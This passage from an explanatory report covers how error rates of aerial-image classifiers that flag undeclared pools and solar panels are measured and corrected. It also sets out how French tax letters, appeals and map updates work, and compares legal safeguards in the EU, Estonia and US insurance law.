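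Suppose 10% of the labelled tiles are hazy, and the prediction sets contain the correct label for 94% of clear tiles and 54% of hazy ones, giving an overall coverage of 90%. If half the tiles in the next survey are hazy, coverage drops to 74%.

Weighting can restore the guarantee in a pure covariate shift. Each labelled tile gets the weight

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

and the program chooses the cut-off from the weighted values. Hazy tiles are five times as common as before and clear tiles a little over half as common, so a hazy tile counts nine times as much as a clear one. The cut-off rises, and more tiles get both labels, until average coverage is back to 90%. An operator can estimate the weights without new labels by training a second classifier to tell old images from new ones, but the guarantee then holds only as well as the estimate.

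Weighting fails if no labelled tile resembles the new ones. If no labelled tile shows a blue roof, for example, there is nothing to give more weight to. With exact weights, the prediction set for a tile very unlike the labelled ones contains both labels, as it should. But estimated weights depend on features, so a blue roof with the same features as pools would probably get an ordinary weight and the set {pool}.

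The guarantee also applies to all tiles together, not to pools or flags separately. A program that always answers {no pool} can therefore have high coverage, just as it can have high accuracy. A developer can guarantee coverage among pools by setting a separate cut-off for each class, but where pools are rare, most flags may still be wrong.

### Checking against other data

A separate source of information can reveal that the network has mistaken a panel for a pool, even when its own scores don't flag the error. One option is to require a detection in images from two dates. In the earlier example, the detector raised 900 false alarms on 90,000 parcels without pools. If half came from passing causes such as glint and half from permanent objects such as panels and blue roofs, requiring two detections would remove almost all the false alarms from passing causes but none of those from permanent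 objects.

The rule also removes some real pools. Among pools present in both vintages, a detector that finds 95% in each would find only about 90% in both, assuming independent errors. More importantly, a pool built between the two flights appears only in the later photographs, and new pools are among those a tax office most wants to find. Agreement between vintages is therefore more useful for deciding which flags to check first than for deciding which to delete.

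A second sensor helps if it records something the first one doesn't and has pixels small enough to show the object. Near infrared may not separate pools from panels well, and Sentinel-2's pixels are too coarse. A second provider's colour photographs can reveal temporary glint or shadow, but a blue panel will probably look blue in both.

Height data are a more promising way to flag doubtful predictions. A pool on a pitched roof is implausible because water lies level. On a roof with a 30° slope, the two sides of a four-metre-wide object differ in height by about 2.3 metres, which is enough to detect because IGN's height measurements are accurate to about 0.4 metres. A program could therefore mark any "pool" with sloping surroundings as doubtful, however high its score. In *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2025) also expect that combining images with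 three-dimensional data can make systems more reliable, though they say this about such systems in general.

The rule would miss panels on flat roofs or lying almost flat in a garden. It could also wrongly flag a pool cut into a steep hillside. But these errors have little to do with colour or haze, so the height check can catch panels that every network in an ensemble misclassifies as pools.

### Testing a whole batch of images

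A single tile may tell an operator little about distribution shift, but many tiles together can show a clear change. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares how one feature is distributed in the training images and in a batch of new ones:

D = max over t of |F_train(t) − F_new(t)|

F(t) is the share of images in which the feature is no greater than t. If the training set is much larger than the batch of n new images, the test gives a warning at the usual 5% level when D exceeds about 1.36/√n. This threshold is 0.34 for 16 images and 0.17 for 64, so a measured difference of 0.25 would trigger a warning only in the larger batch. Testing 500 features separately requires a stricter level, because about 25 of them would otherwise trigger a warning by chance.

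Almansour and Tonguz tried this and several other tests on batches of 16, 32 and 64 images. Detection generally improved with larger batches, and they conclude that batch tests were more effective than scores for single images. The Cramér–von Mises test consistently detected the change from NWPU-RESISC45 to UCMerced, even with 16 images, while the Hellinger distance rarely detected it in small batches. A test's performance could also vary with the network and the set of new images.

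The detection rate counts only batches that had changed, so a test that always gave a warning would score 100%. An operator would also need to run the test on batches of familiar photographs and count the false warnings. Each batch in the experiment came entirely from the new collection, which makes the change easier to detect than if only a few tiles were new.

If one tile in 200 shows a blue roof and the rest are unchanged, D can't exceed 0.005, apart from chance variation. Detecting so small a difference would take about 74,000 tiles. A French *département* has several hundred thousand tiles of 80 metres, which is enough, but with that many the test would also flag harmless differences in light. The operator therefore has to consider the size of the difference as well as its statistical significance.

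A batch test would be most useful for a sudden change that affects nearly every image, such as a new camera or provider. When the French panel classifier moved from Google's images to IGN's, its detections gave little sign of the panels it missed. A batch test doesn't depend on those detections, so it might have given a warning before anyone used the results. It could not have shown how many panels were missing, because estimating that number requires a sample of places that people have checked.

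## Measuring the error rate with checked samples and registers

To find out how many errors a detector makes on new photographs, someone has to look at a random sample of places and decide what is really there. An official register can replace some of this work, but registers contain errors too.

### How many flags to check

Precision is easier to measure than recall. The operator only has to draw flags at random and check them. If the true precision is p and the operator checks n flags, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about

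m = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Solving for n gives the number of checks needed for a chosen margin:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/m²

For a precision of 70% and a margin of 3 percentage points, n = 3.84 × 0.21/0.0009, or about 900.

| True precision | Margin of 10 points | Margin of 5 points | Margin of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96 | 384 | 1,067 |
| 70% | 81 | 323 | 896 |
| 90% | 35 | 138 | 384 |

An operator who doesn't know the precision can assume 50%, the value that requires the most checks. A short list needs fewer checks. The French pool search of 2022 produced an average of about 2,200 flags per *département*, and a list of that length needs about 635 checks instead of 900. Comparing two vintages requires more checks for the same margin of error, because both measurements are uncertain. With 900 checks on each, the margin on the difference is about 4 percentage points.

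French officials check every flag, so the tax authority eventually learns the classifier's precision. Checking a sample would give an estimate before thousands of flags go out to local offices. The sample has to be random, because the top of a list sorted by score will usually contain fewer mistakes than the rest.

The margin of error doesn't cover mistakes by the people who check the samples. For *Nationally Consistent, Locally Incomplete*, the 2026 audit of French solar registers, the researchers relabelled 500 detections without looking at the first labels. The new labels matched the first ones in 94% of cases overall, but in only 32 of 40 cases in Paris, where the measured precision rose from 17.5% to 27.5% with the new labels.

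### Finding the pools that the detector missed

To measure recall, the operator also has to check places the detector didn't flag, and nearly all of these are empty. Suppose an area has 100,000 parcels with no declared pool, and 2,140 of them have an undeclared one. A simple random sample of 2,000 parcels would include about 43 pools. If the detector's recall is 82%, an estimate based on 43 pools would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Reducing it to 3 points would take a sample of about 29,000 parcels.

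Stratified sampling divides the parcels into groups, called strata, and takes a separate random sample from each. The estimated number of pools is

Total = Σ_h N_h × p_h

where N_h is the number of parcels in stratum h and p_h is the share of checked parcels there that have a pool. In this example, the operator checks 500 flagged parcels and 1,500 others.

| Stratum | Parcels | Checked | Pools found | Share with a pool | Estimated pools |
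|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,500 | 500 | 350 | 70% | 1,750 |
| Not flagged | 97,500 | 1,500 | 6 | 0.4% | 390 |
| Both | 100,000 | 2,000 | 356 | | 2,140 |

The estimated recall is 1,750/2,140, or 82%. Without weights, the estimate would be 350/356, or 98%, which is too high because the operator checked one in five flagged parcels but only one in 65 of the others.

With only six pools as evidence, the true number of missed pools could plausibly be anywhere from 140 to 850, which puts recall between 67% and 92%. Stratifying cut the margin of error on the total number of pools from about 640 to 330, but it hardly improved the estimate of recall. That estimate depends on the unflagged parcels, and a simple random sample would have included even more of them.

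The estimate of recall becomes more precise if the operator also divides the unflagged parcels by score. Suppose 4,000 of them scored just below the threshold and contain 300 of the 390 missed pools. Checking 500 of these parcels and 1,000 of the other unflagged ones would reduce the margin of error on recall to roughly 8 percentage points without adding any checks.

People who map forests and farmland use the same weighted estimators to calculate areas. *Regression coefficient estimation from remote sensing maps* (Lu, Kluger and colleagues, 2024) explains that adding up a map's pixels can give a biased area because some pixels are mislabelled. It cites a study in which people who labelled sharp images found 40 to 47% more forest in the world's drylands than earlier maps had shown. In the pool example, counting flags would give 2,500 undeclared pools, 17% too many. If the operator has already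 drawn a simple random sample, a post-stratified estimator applies the weights afterwards.

Another way to measure recall is to inspect a few places completely. Malof and colleagues did this in 2019 after adapting their Californian panel detector to Connecticut. Inspectors looked through all the imagery of two towns with the detections drawn on top.

| Town | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Durham | 91% | 75% |
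| Trumbull | 86% | 88% |

This was much faster than outlining every panel by hand, though inspectors who can see the detections may look less carefully elsewhere. Two towns are a small sample of the state's 168, especially since their recall differs by 13 points. Neither method finds pools that are invisible in the photograph, such as those under trees, so both overstate the share of all pools that the detector finds.

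### When a good average hides a bad district

The table shows an invented region with 10,000 flags.

| District and housing | Flags | Real pools | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coast, detached villas | 6,000 | 5,100 | 85% |
| Suburbs, houses with gardens | 3,000 | 2,400 | 80% |
| Hill villages, farmhouses | 600 | 450 | 75% |
| Old port, terraces with blue roofs | 400 | 80 | 20% |
| Whole region | 10,000 | 8,030 | 80% |

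Four in five flags in the old port are wrong, but leaving the district out would raise the regional average share of correct flags by less than 3 points. A random sample of 900 flags would include about 36 from the port, of which perhaps seven would show pools. That is enough to reveal the problem if the operator breaks the results down by district. If the operator reports only the average, the port's officials will receive a list consisting mostly of roofs mistaken for pools.

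Paris is a real case, even though its precision of 27.5% rests on just 40 detections, because that is far below the national figure of 82% from the same audit. Housing type can also affect the error rate within a district, as the German classifier's false alarms in densely built Bonn suggest, but it doesn't always. *Towards unsupervised assessment with open-source data* (Kasmi, Dubus and colleagues, 2022) quotes similar recall for DeepSolar, an American panel detector, in residential areas (88.5%) and elsewhere (90.5%).

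Reporting results for more groups takes more checks because each group needs its own sample. The audit's researchers calculated that they needed at least 19,200 checks to report on 96 *départements*, but only 2,600 to report on 13 regions. A tax office could reduce the number of checks by accepting a margin of error of 10 percentage points per district and checking more flags only where the first results looked bad.

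### Combining a few checks with many predictions

Prediction-powered inference combines a small checked sample with the model's predictions for every place. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate an average by subtracting the model's measured error from its average prediction:

θ = (1/N) Σ f(x) − (1/n) Σ (f(x) − y)

Here f(x) is the prediction and y the correct label. The first sum covers all N places and the second only the n checked ones. The 95% confidence interval is

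θ ± 1.96 × √(σ²_error/n + σ²_f/N)

where σ²_error is the variance of f(x) − y and σ²_f is the variance of the predictions. N is so large that the last term hardly matters. If the predictions are good, their errors vary less than the labels do, and the interval is narrower than one based on the checked labels alone. A poor model makes the interval wider but doesn't invalidate it. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that survey statisticians already knew this formula as the difference estimator.

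A simple random sample of 2,000 from the same 100,000 parcels, 2.5% of which the detector flagged, might contain 15 false flags and 8 missed pools. The detector would then overstate the share of parcels with a pool by (15 − 8)/2,000, or 0.35 percentage points, and the corrected share would be 2.15%. The table compares the margins of error for different methods with 2,000 checks.

| Method | Parcels checked | Margin on the number of pools |
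|---|---|---|
| Checked labels only | Simple random sample | ±640 |
| Prediction-powered inference | Simple random sample | ±480 |
| Post-stratified estimator | Simple random sample | ±420 |
| Stratified estimator | 500 flagged, 1,500 others | ±330 |

For a simple count of pools, choosing the right parcels to check helps more than using the newer formula, prediction-powered inference. That formula is more useful for questions the area estimators don't cover, such as how the number of pools varies with income.

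Angelopoulos and colleagues tested prediction-powered inference on deforestation in the Amazon between 2000 and 2015, using 1,596 labels that came largely from field visits. They repeatedly treated a random part of the labels as known and the rest as unknown. Treating the satellite-based predictions as correct gave a narrow interval that missed the true deforestation rate. Establishing that any deforestation had occurred required 21 labels with prediction-powered inference and 35 with the labels alone.

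Lu and colleagues used it to measure relationships, such as how forest cover in the United States changes with elevation. In two of their four examples, they could calculate the correct answers. The errors in estimates from the maps alone ranged from −19% to +64%, and only one of the confidence intervals for these estimates contained the correct value. Adding the maps to the checked data helped as much as having between 1.2 and 16.7 times as many checks. The highest figure is for household income, which they knew everywhere without a map, and the next highest is 6.6.

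The checked places must be a random sample of the area, and the model must not have trained on them. An operator with few labels may need them for both training and checking. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) trains several models, each with a different part of the labels left out, and measures each model's error on that part. In an Amazon example with 319 labels, this gave narrower confidence intervals than splitting the labels once between training and checking.

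None of these intervals applies to an individual household. An office could know the number of undeclared pools in a town to within 5% and still not know whether a particular flag is correct.

### Comparing totals with the French solar register

Comparing a classifier's output with a register requires no new labels. The French register of solar installations lists the number of small systems in each town and their combined capacity. In 2022 Kasmi and colleagues ran their panel detector over nine *départements*, added up the estimated capacity in each town and compared it with the register. The average error was 47%, against 18% on the test set, so they concluded that the test set overstated accuracy by about 30 percentage points.

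The two figures aren't quite comparable. The researchers treated the whole test set as one town with 1,485 installations, so overestimates and underestimates largely cancel out. They cancel much less in a village with five installations. One *département* also accounts for much of the difference.

| *Département* | Registered capacity, megawatts | Estimated capacity, megawatts | Estimated / registered |
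|---|---|---|---|
| Nord | 22.1 | 52.8 | 2.39 |
| Loire-Atlantique | 52.0 | 34.2 | 0.66 |
| Haute-Savoie | 32.2 | 21.8 | 0.68 |
| Hérault | 35.4 | 39.9 | 1.13 |
| The other five | 151.5 | 132.2 | 0.87 |
| All nine | 293.1 | 280.8 | 0.96 |

The total is within 4% of the register only because the excess in the Nord offsets shortfalls elsewhere. Without the Nord, the estimate would be 16% too low.

Comparing detections with the register can also show whether a change to the software reduces the error. Discarding detections that were not on a building cut the average error in the Nord from 224% to 130%, but raised it from 33% to 39% in Loire-Atlantique, where the detector already found too few panels. The comparison doesn't explain the errors, as Kasmi and colleagues acknowledge in their later study of image providers. Every disagreement also counts as the detector's mistake, even if the register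 is incomplete.

### The 2026 audit of the registers

*Nationally Consistent, Locally Incomplete* reverses the comparison and uses corrected detections to look for gaps in the registers. It starts with 589,623 detections from *OpenPVMapper*, with a combined capacity of 2.90 gigawatts, and corrects the capacity in each *département*:

Corrected capacity = (P/R) × detected capacity

Multiplying the number of detections by P/R, where P is precision and R is recall, gives the number of real installations. With D detections, N real installations and TP correct detections, P/R = (TP/D)/(TP/N) = N/D. The correction assumes that the detector covered the whole area, the checked samples were representative, errors don't depend on an installation's size, and the conversion from panel area to capacity is right on average.

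The researchers checked 18,023 detections for precision and looked for 13,847 independently located installations among the detections for recall. The audit is Bayesian, which means that it describes P and R by probability distributions that the checks update. If a *département* has TP correct and FP false detections in its sample, for example, its precision follows

P ~ Beta(a + TP, b + FP)

where a and b come from the results of all *départements* together. The program draws 10,000 pairs of P and R and calculates the corrected capacity for each. It reports a discrepancy only if the register's figure lies outside the central 99% of the results. A simpler formula gives nearly the same margin at 95% confidence:

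±1.96 × √((1 − P)/(P n_P) + (1 − R)/(R n_R))

The researchers planned to check at least 120 detections and 80 known installations per *département*. Using test scores of 0.81 for precision and 0.96 for recall, they expected a margin of about 10%. National recall was only 0.61, and with that value the same formula gives a margin of 19%. Extra checks brought the median margin to 16%. An operator who plans a sample from test scores may check far too few places.

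The corrected national capacity was 4.03 gigawatts, with a 99% interval of 3.96 to 4.11. The figure in the grid operator RTE's connection records was 3.90, a difference of 3.3%. I would not read much into how close these figures are, because the estimate depends on an assumed 5.5 square metres of panel per kilowatt. The researchers consider 5.0 to 6.0 plausible, and that range would put the total between 3.7 and 4.4 gigawatts.

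The local differences are more informative. RTE's records fell short of the estimated capacity in 25 of 93 areas, while chance alone would produce about one discrepancy. In 18 of the 25, the shortfall remained when the researchers allowed the detector's errors to vary with installation size. In Corse-du-Sud, the records contained 39% of the estimated capacity. Two of the researchers work or have worked for RTE, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the gaps.

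The public version of the register looked even worse, with 32 areas falling short. Most of these shortfalls came from a privacy rule that hides the figures for towns with fewer than ten installations. When the researchers added the hidden capacity back, only eight areas still fell short.

### Detector error or missing record

A panel detected in the photograph but absent from the register may be a false detection, a missing record or a record under the wrong address. If a panel appears only in the register, the detector may have missed it or the owner may have installed it after the flight. To exclude later installations, the audit counts only connections made by the day of the photograph. It also measures precision and recall without using the register, so gaps in the register aren't counted as detector errors.

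The audit found no significant gap in RTE's records in the Nord, so the detector's excess there in 2022 probably consisted mostly of false detections. However, the photographs and the software may have changed between those detections and the audit.

Elsewhere the errors seem to be in the records. Small local companies distribute electricity in some towns and report their connections to RTE separately from the main distributor. In these towns the ratio of registered to detected capacity was 42% lower than in other towns of the same *département*. After adjusting for town size, the detector found about as much capacity in both groups, so a difference in its performance is unlikely to explain the gap. This reporting problem accounts for 77 of the 172 megawatts missing from the 18 areas, and the researchers found no cause for the other 95.

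Some of the capacity missing from the register may not belong there. Off-grid panels need no connection, and panels that heat water look much like those that generate electricity. If the detector and the people checking it both mistook water-heating panels for electric ones, the corrected capacity would be too high, and relabelling would not reveal the error.

The audit also reports that recall did not depend on the year of the photographs. This is weak evidence that the detector copes with distribution shift, because the test first adjusts for each *département*'s F1 score, which is partly calculated from recall. If the detector had missed more panels in one year's photographs, the adjustment would have removed much of the effect.

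A tax office faces the same problem with its list of declared pools, since a detection missing from the list may be a mistake or exactly what the office is looking for. It can estimate how many pools are undeclared with the capture–recapture method, which ecologists use to count animals from two incomplete surveys:

All pools = declared pools × detected pools / pools that are both

In the earlier register example, owners declared 9,400 pools. After checks remove the false detections, 9,500 detected pools remain, of which 8,930 are declared. The formula gives 9,400 × 9,500/8,930 = 10,000 pools, so 600 are undeclared. This is correct because the example assumes the same recall for declared and undeclared pools. If the detector found only 80% of the undeclared pools, the formula would give about 505 undeclared pools instead of the true 600.

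## From a flagged image to a decision about a household

An official can't judge whether a particular flag is right from an estimate of how many undeclared pools a town has. Suppose the French network has outlined a row of solar panels in a garden as a pool. The owner has never declared a pool, so the outline doesn't match the tax records and becomes a flag. Several people can still correct the mistake before it costs the owner money, and each has different evidence.

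| Step | New evidence | What it can catch | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official's check | A person's view of the photograph, the map and the tax file | Panels, tarpaulins, blue roofs | Pools that aren't fixed to the ground, pools on the wrong parcel |
| Owner's reply | Knowledge of the garden | Almost any mistake | Any mistake, if the owner doesn't reply or misunderstands the rule |
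| Tax notice | The amount charged | A wrong area or completion date | Errors the owner doesn't notice |
| Claim to the tax office | The owner's documents and photographs | Any of the above | Claims made too late |
| Court | A judge from outside the tax authority | Errors the office refused to correct | Cases where the owner has given up |

### What the official can see

According to the DGFiP, officials check flags in a program that displays the detections on the photograph. Flagged panels are harder to reject on a lawn than on a roof, because the official is looking at the same pixels the network processed, so a blur or shadow that caused the network's error may also mislead the official.

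Even a sharp photograph may not show whether a pool is fixed to the ground and therefore taxable, because an official can't see from above whether a round pool stands on the grass or has a concrete base. When a pool is beside an unclear boundary, the official can tell which property it belongs to only if the map and the photograph line up.

### How often people overrule a wrong suggestion

There appears to be no public test of how often French officials accept wrong flags. The closest evidence comes from medical images. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The radiologists showed strong automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. The least experienced chose the correct category for about 80% of the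 images when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

Officials probably do much better than this on clear photographs, because telling a pool from a solar panel is easier than grading a mammogram, but the comparison is more worrying for blurred ones.

A high share of false flags could instead lead officials to miss real pools. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in pictures that resembled baggage X-rays. Participants missed 7% of the tools when 50% of the pictures contained one, 16% when 10% did and 30% when 1% did. If the same holds for aerial photographs, a list on which 40% of flags are real pools should cause few extra misses, but a list on which 1% are real could cause many more.

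For owners, the number of false flags that officials let through matters more, and the French figures allow a rough estimate of it. If 6% of the 148,700 flags that officials validated in 2022 were wrong, as the trial's 94% confirmation rate might suggest, about 8,900 mistakes reached owners. Officials rejected another 60,100 flags, so they would have caught 87% of the false ones.

Suppose officials are just as careful with a list on which 60% of flags are false. Out of 1,000 flags, they would let through about 78 of the 600 false ones along with the 400 real pools. About 16% of the letters would be mistaken, compared with 6% before. The second search does seem to have fewer real pools to find. It had found 40,000 untaxed pools across two-thirds of the country by October 2025, according to CNIG's *Réunion du pôle de coordination avec les territoires* (2025), the minutes of a meeting at France's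 council for geographic information.

An office could measure its own catch rate by including some flags with known answers in the ordinary list. It could also have a second official judge a sample without seeing the first official's verdict, as the auditors of the French solar registers did.

### The letter and the reply

In June 2023 the tax office in the Gard, in southern France, wrote to owners of detected pools, by email where possible. Echo du Mardi's *Les Impôts préviennent les propriétaires gardois de piscine non-déclarée* (2023) describes the procedure. Owners had 30 days to declare the pool on the tax website, where a label marked the property concerned. They had to enter the pool's completion date, features and area. The office provided a video explaining how to do this and a paper form for people without internet access. Owners were to send questions or objections through the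 website's secure messaging.

All of this assumes that there is a pool. An owner with garden panels has no completion date to enter and must write a message instead. The owner also can't correct the property's description directly. According to *Vrai ou faux*, a DGFiP leaflet about the website, the owner has to ask the land tax office, which opens the declaration for correction if it sees a reason to.

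If an owner ignores the letter, an official can work out the pool's area from the photograph. Failing to file a declaration on time can also bring a €150 fine, according to Pirès Beaune and Amiel. An owner with no pool has nothing to declare and shouldn't owe the fine, but may have to explain that to the tax office.

The two deputies also think many owners act in good faith. Some didn't know the rule, and some had heard from the builder that their pool would not be taxable. The deputies want to require pool companies to tell customers about the tax.

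### What the 94% means

The trial's 94% confirmation rate is good evidence that few letters went to people who had panels or tarpaulins instead of pools, since people are unlikely to confirm a pool they don't have.

The 94% confirmation rate is weaker evidence that the pools were taxable. An owner who doesn't know about the "fixed to the ground" test may confirm a pool that fails it, and some people will pay €200 a year rather than argue. It is also unclear from the press kit whether the 94% covers everyone the authority contacted or only those who replied. If it wrote to 1,000 owners, 800 replied and 755 confirmed, the confirmations would be 94% of the replies but 76% of the owners contacted.

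The DGFiP later gave a lower total, telling the meeting at CNIG that the 2022 search had identified 125,000 untaxed pools, nearly 24,000 fewer than officials had validated. The validated total may include the trial's pools, which would explain most of the gap. Owners' objections might then account for the remaining 3,000 or so, fewer than one in 30 pools. But the totals are rounded and may count different things.

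### The tax and the appeal

If nobody corrects the mistake, the owner receives a tax bill. The back tax covers up to four years at the current year's rates, so at a typical €200 a year it can reach €800, plus any fine. An owner who can prove that the pool is only two years old can therefore halve a four-year bill without disputing that the pool exists.

An owner disputes the bill by sending the tax office a formal claim, which the DGFiP accepts through the same secure messaging. Pirès Beaune and Amiel give the deadline for the tax on second homes as 31 December of the year after the authority issues the bill. The same deadline applies to property tax, so a person billed in 2026 has until the end of 2027. The claim suspends payment only if the owner asks for that.

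The office normally has six months to decide. If it doesn't reply in that time, the only effect is that the owner can go straight to court, with no time limit, according to BOFiP (2021), the authority's official commentary on tax law. After an explicit refusal, the owner has two months to go to court. Few people are likely to do so over a few hundred euros, so the number of court cases would be a poor measure of the number of mistakes.

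### A shape that stays on the map

The DGFiP now also uses detections to add missing pools and buildings to the cadastral map, so a detection can stay on record after the tax decision. An official decides whether to add each shape, and can move its outline or ask surveyors to measure it on the ground.

DGFiP's *Ajout des formes « vues du ciel » au plan cadastral* (2025) explains how the map distinguishes these shapes. In one of the two file formats, buildings seen from the sky have the code 03 and pools the code 66. In the other, they have their own layers. They also get different symbols. Map users can therefore tell where a shape came from if their software keeps the code, but the code doesn't show that anyone has visited the site.

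Visits used to give owners a chance to notice mistakes. In its June 2023 reply to Barthès, the finance ministry said that drawing a building on the map had previously required a visit with the owner present, because surveyors can't enter without permission. Using aerial outlines avoids some of these visits, and the ministry considers this cheaper and less intrusive. That is a benefit, but an owner whom nobody visits may not know that the map has changed.

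The authority also supplies the map to public bodies and businesses as a data stream, according to DGFiP's *PCI NG* (2026), slides about replacing the ageing map software. The new shapes are open data as well, so correcting the official map does not correct the copies that others have downloaded. Participants at the CNIG meeting asked for dated yearly editions of the map, which would help to trace a mistake but would also preserve it. The authority is considering these editions and is working with the national archives on yearly deposits.

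The replacement software won't remove wrong shapes by itself. According to the DGFiP slides, existing defects must be carried over to the new system so that staff can correct them later. From the end of 2027, staff should be able to validate changes in a private workspace before publishing them. It is unclear from the published descriptions whether a successful tax appeal also removes the pool from the map.

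### European and French law

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, protects people from decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and national laws that contain suitable safeguards. A tax bill has legal effects, but an official checks every case flagged in France, so the decision isn't solely automated if the check is genuine. European data protection authorities expect the reviewer to have the competence and authority to change the outcome.

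An official who approved everything would not meet that standard. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice also ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that calculating a score can itself count as an automated decision if the recipient relies heavily on the score. The French authority can point out that its officials rejected 29% of flags in 2022. The high rejection rate helps its case here because it shows that officials do overrule the software.

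The EU AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which it lists by purpose. Finding untaxed property isn't on the list. Recital 59, part of the act's explanatory preamble, adds that systems meant specifically for administrative proceedings by tax authorities should not count as high-risk law-enforcement systems. The act's right to an explanation covers only decisions based on listed systems, so a pool owner can't rely on it. Someone who loses home insurance can't either, because life and health are the only kinds of insurance on the list.

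French law goes further, with Article L311-3-1 of the code on relations between the public and the administration covering individual decisions based on an algorithm even if a person was also involved. The authority must state in the decision that it used an algorithm. On request, it must also explain how the algorithm contributed, which data it used and how it weighted them. Exceptions include information whose disclosure would hamper the search for offences.

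How this rule applies to a pool is less clear. The first letter invites the owner to declare the pool, so it may not count as a decision, and the later tax may rest on what the owner declared. The authority could therefore argue that no algorithm determined the bill, even though the owner received the letter only because of one. The owner needs the information most when that letter arrives.

Article 47 of the French data protection act requires an authority that makes fully automated decisions to control the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain in detail how it was applied to the person. France's constitutional court ruled in 2018 that software which can revise its own rules without the authority's control can't be the sole basis for such a decision. A tax office that took officials out of the decision and let the network adapt itself to each new set of photographs would probably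 conflict with both rules.

### Tallinn's search for illegal buildings

Tallinn, the capital of Estonia, plans to start a similar search in January 2027. ERR News' *Tallinn to use satellite imagery to detect illegal buildings* reports that the city has hired the company Datel, whose service Catanova compares satellite images with the national building register. Datel developed Catanova with the European Space Agency and has so far sold it mainly to municipalities in Spain. Catanova will search the whole city except the island of Aegna and list buildings that are missing from the register or whose footprints differ significantly from it.

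The size of difference that counts as "significant" will work like a detection threshold. A tall house that leans in the image can seem to have moved or grown. The register may also be wrong, in which case the building is legal and the record needs correcting.

Tallinn says it will use the list to decide where to look more closely. If an inspection confirms a discrepancy, officials will assess whether the owner can bring the structure into line with the rules. Older aerial photographs will help them date it. An inspection can settle questions that images cannot, which matters more here than for a French pool because the owner may have to alter or remove a building. The city has not yet published error rates, and results from Spanish towns would be a poor guide to those in a northern city with snow and low winter sun.

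### American insurers and aerial images

Home insurers in the United States use aerial images to judge roofs, trees and clutter, and sometimes refuse to renew a policy because of what they see. The homeowner must then find other cover, often at a higher price, so a mistake can cost the homeowner much more than a French pool tax.

Well-documented errors are hard to find. SlashGear's *Insurance Companies Are Using Drone Images To Cancel Customers' Policy Renewals* describes the case of Joan Van Kuren of Modesto, California, whose insurer, CSAA, refused to renew her policy because of a "substantial increase in hazards" around her home. She believed a drone had taken the pictures. CSAA denied using one but confirmed that it had relied on aerial imagery. In Austin, Texas, another insurer emailed Tracy Gartenmann images of her home and gave her two months to trim her trees. Neither account establishes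 that the insurer misread the image or that a classifier made the judgement. But the insurers treated the two owners very differently, giving Gartenmann a specific task and a deadline and Van Kuren a vague reason.

State rules differ too. The most detailed is Georgia's House Bill 1344, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Rabb (2026), in *Georgia's 'Strongest Insurance Bill' Kicks in Jan. 1*, lists its requirements for state-licensed insurers that cancel or refuse to renew a policy on the basis of aerial or satellite images:

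- The notice must include the date-stamped images or explain how to see them.
- The images must be no more than 12 months old at the time of the decision.
- The insurer must explain how to appeal.
- The owner gets 60 days to fix the problem.

In France, a pool could easily be flagged from a photograph older than Georgia allows. Old photographs do less harm with pools, which rarely disappear, than with roofs, which owners repair. Even a 12-month-old photograph may be too old for a roof. Rabb reports that David Tobias of Nearmap, which sells aerial images and property data, warned insurers that an image within the age limit may still predate a completed repair. He advised them to decide when they need additional evidence before acting.

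Time for repairs doesn't help an owner whose insurer mistook a shadow for roof damage. Indiana's rules deal with such errors separately from real defects. According to NCOIL's *Indiana Aerial Image Law* (2026), the insurer must have an appeal process for correcting errors and misunderstandings, and must also give the owner at least 60 days to fix real defects. The insurer may inspect the work. Once the owner has proved that the defects are gone, the insurer has to offer a renewal unless it has an unrelated reason not to.

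The National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL) is also promoting a model law for other states, the *Act Regarding Insurers' Use of Aerial Images* (2026). The act defines an aerial image as one from an "airborne platform", which arguably leaves out satellites. It also excludes surplus-lines insurance, the lightly regulated market where people often buy coverage when ordinary insurers turn them down.

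California's new law is broader but less specific. SB 1301, which the governor signed in September 2026, requires insurers to give clear reasons for not renewing a home policy, usually 90 days in advance, and to let the owner fix any problem. *Newsom signs fire insurance reforms but vetoes two bills* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes these as general rules, and they are not limited to decisions based on images.

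The California Legislature's *AB75* would require insurers to tell customers every year, on a separate page in large bold type, that they collect aerial images and that customers can ask for copies. Another bill, AB 1559, sponsored by the state's insurance commissioner, would limit the age of images to 180 days, according to Insurance Journal (2026). It would also give owners the right to dispute an image's accuracy and request an in-person inspection, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The right to request an inspection is probably the most valuable of these when a classification is wrong, because an inspection provides evidence that the image doesn't contain.

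### What a notice should contain

A useful notice would show the owner what the official saw. For a French pool, it would include the photograph of the garden with the detected outline and the parcel boundary drawn on it, the date of the flight, and the area and completion date the office assumed. Officials already see the detections on a photograph when they check them, so adding the picture to the letter should take little extra work. The photographs are public, but an owner who looks one up still doesn't know which edition the network used or what it outlined.

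Each item helps a household spot a different mistake. The owner of the garden panels would recognise them in the photograph. The outline and boundary would show that the office has billed the wrong neighbour. The date matters to someone who has since filled in a pool or, in an insurance case, replaced a roof. A sentence on the legal test would help the owner of a pool that stands on the grass.

The reply form should offer "there is no pool here" and "this pool isn't mine" as prominently as the option to declare a pool. It should say what evidence the office accepts, when the office will reply, whether the owner has to pay in the meantime and how to get an inspection. When the office accepts a correction, it should update the tax file and the cadastral map and tell the people who retrain the network. Otherwise the owner may get another letter about the same panels after the next flight.
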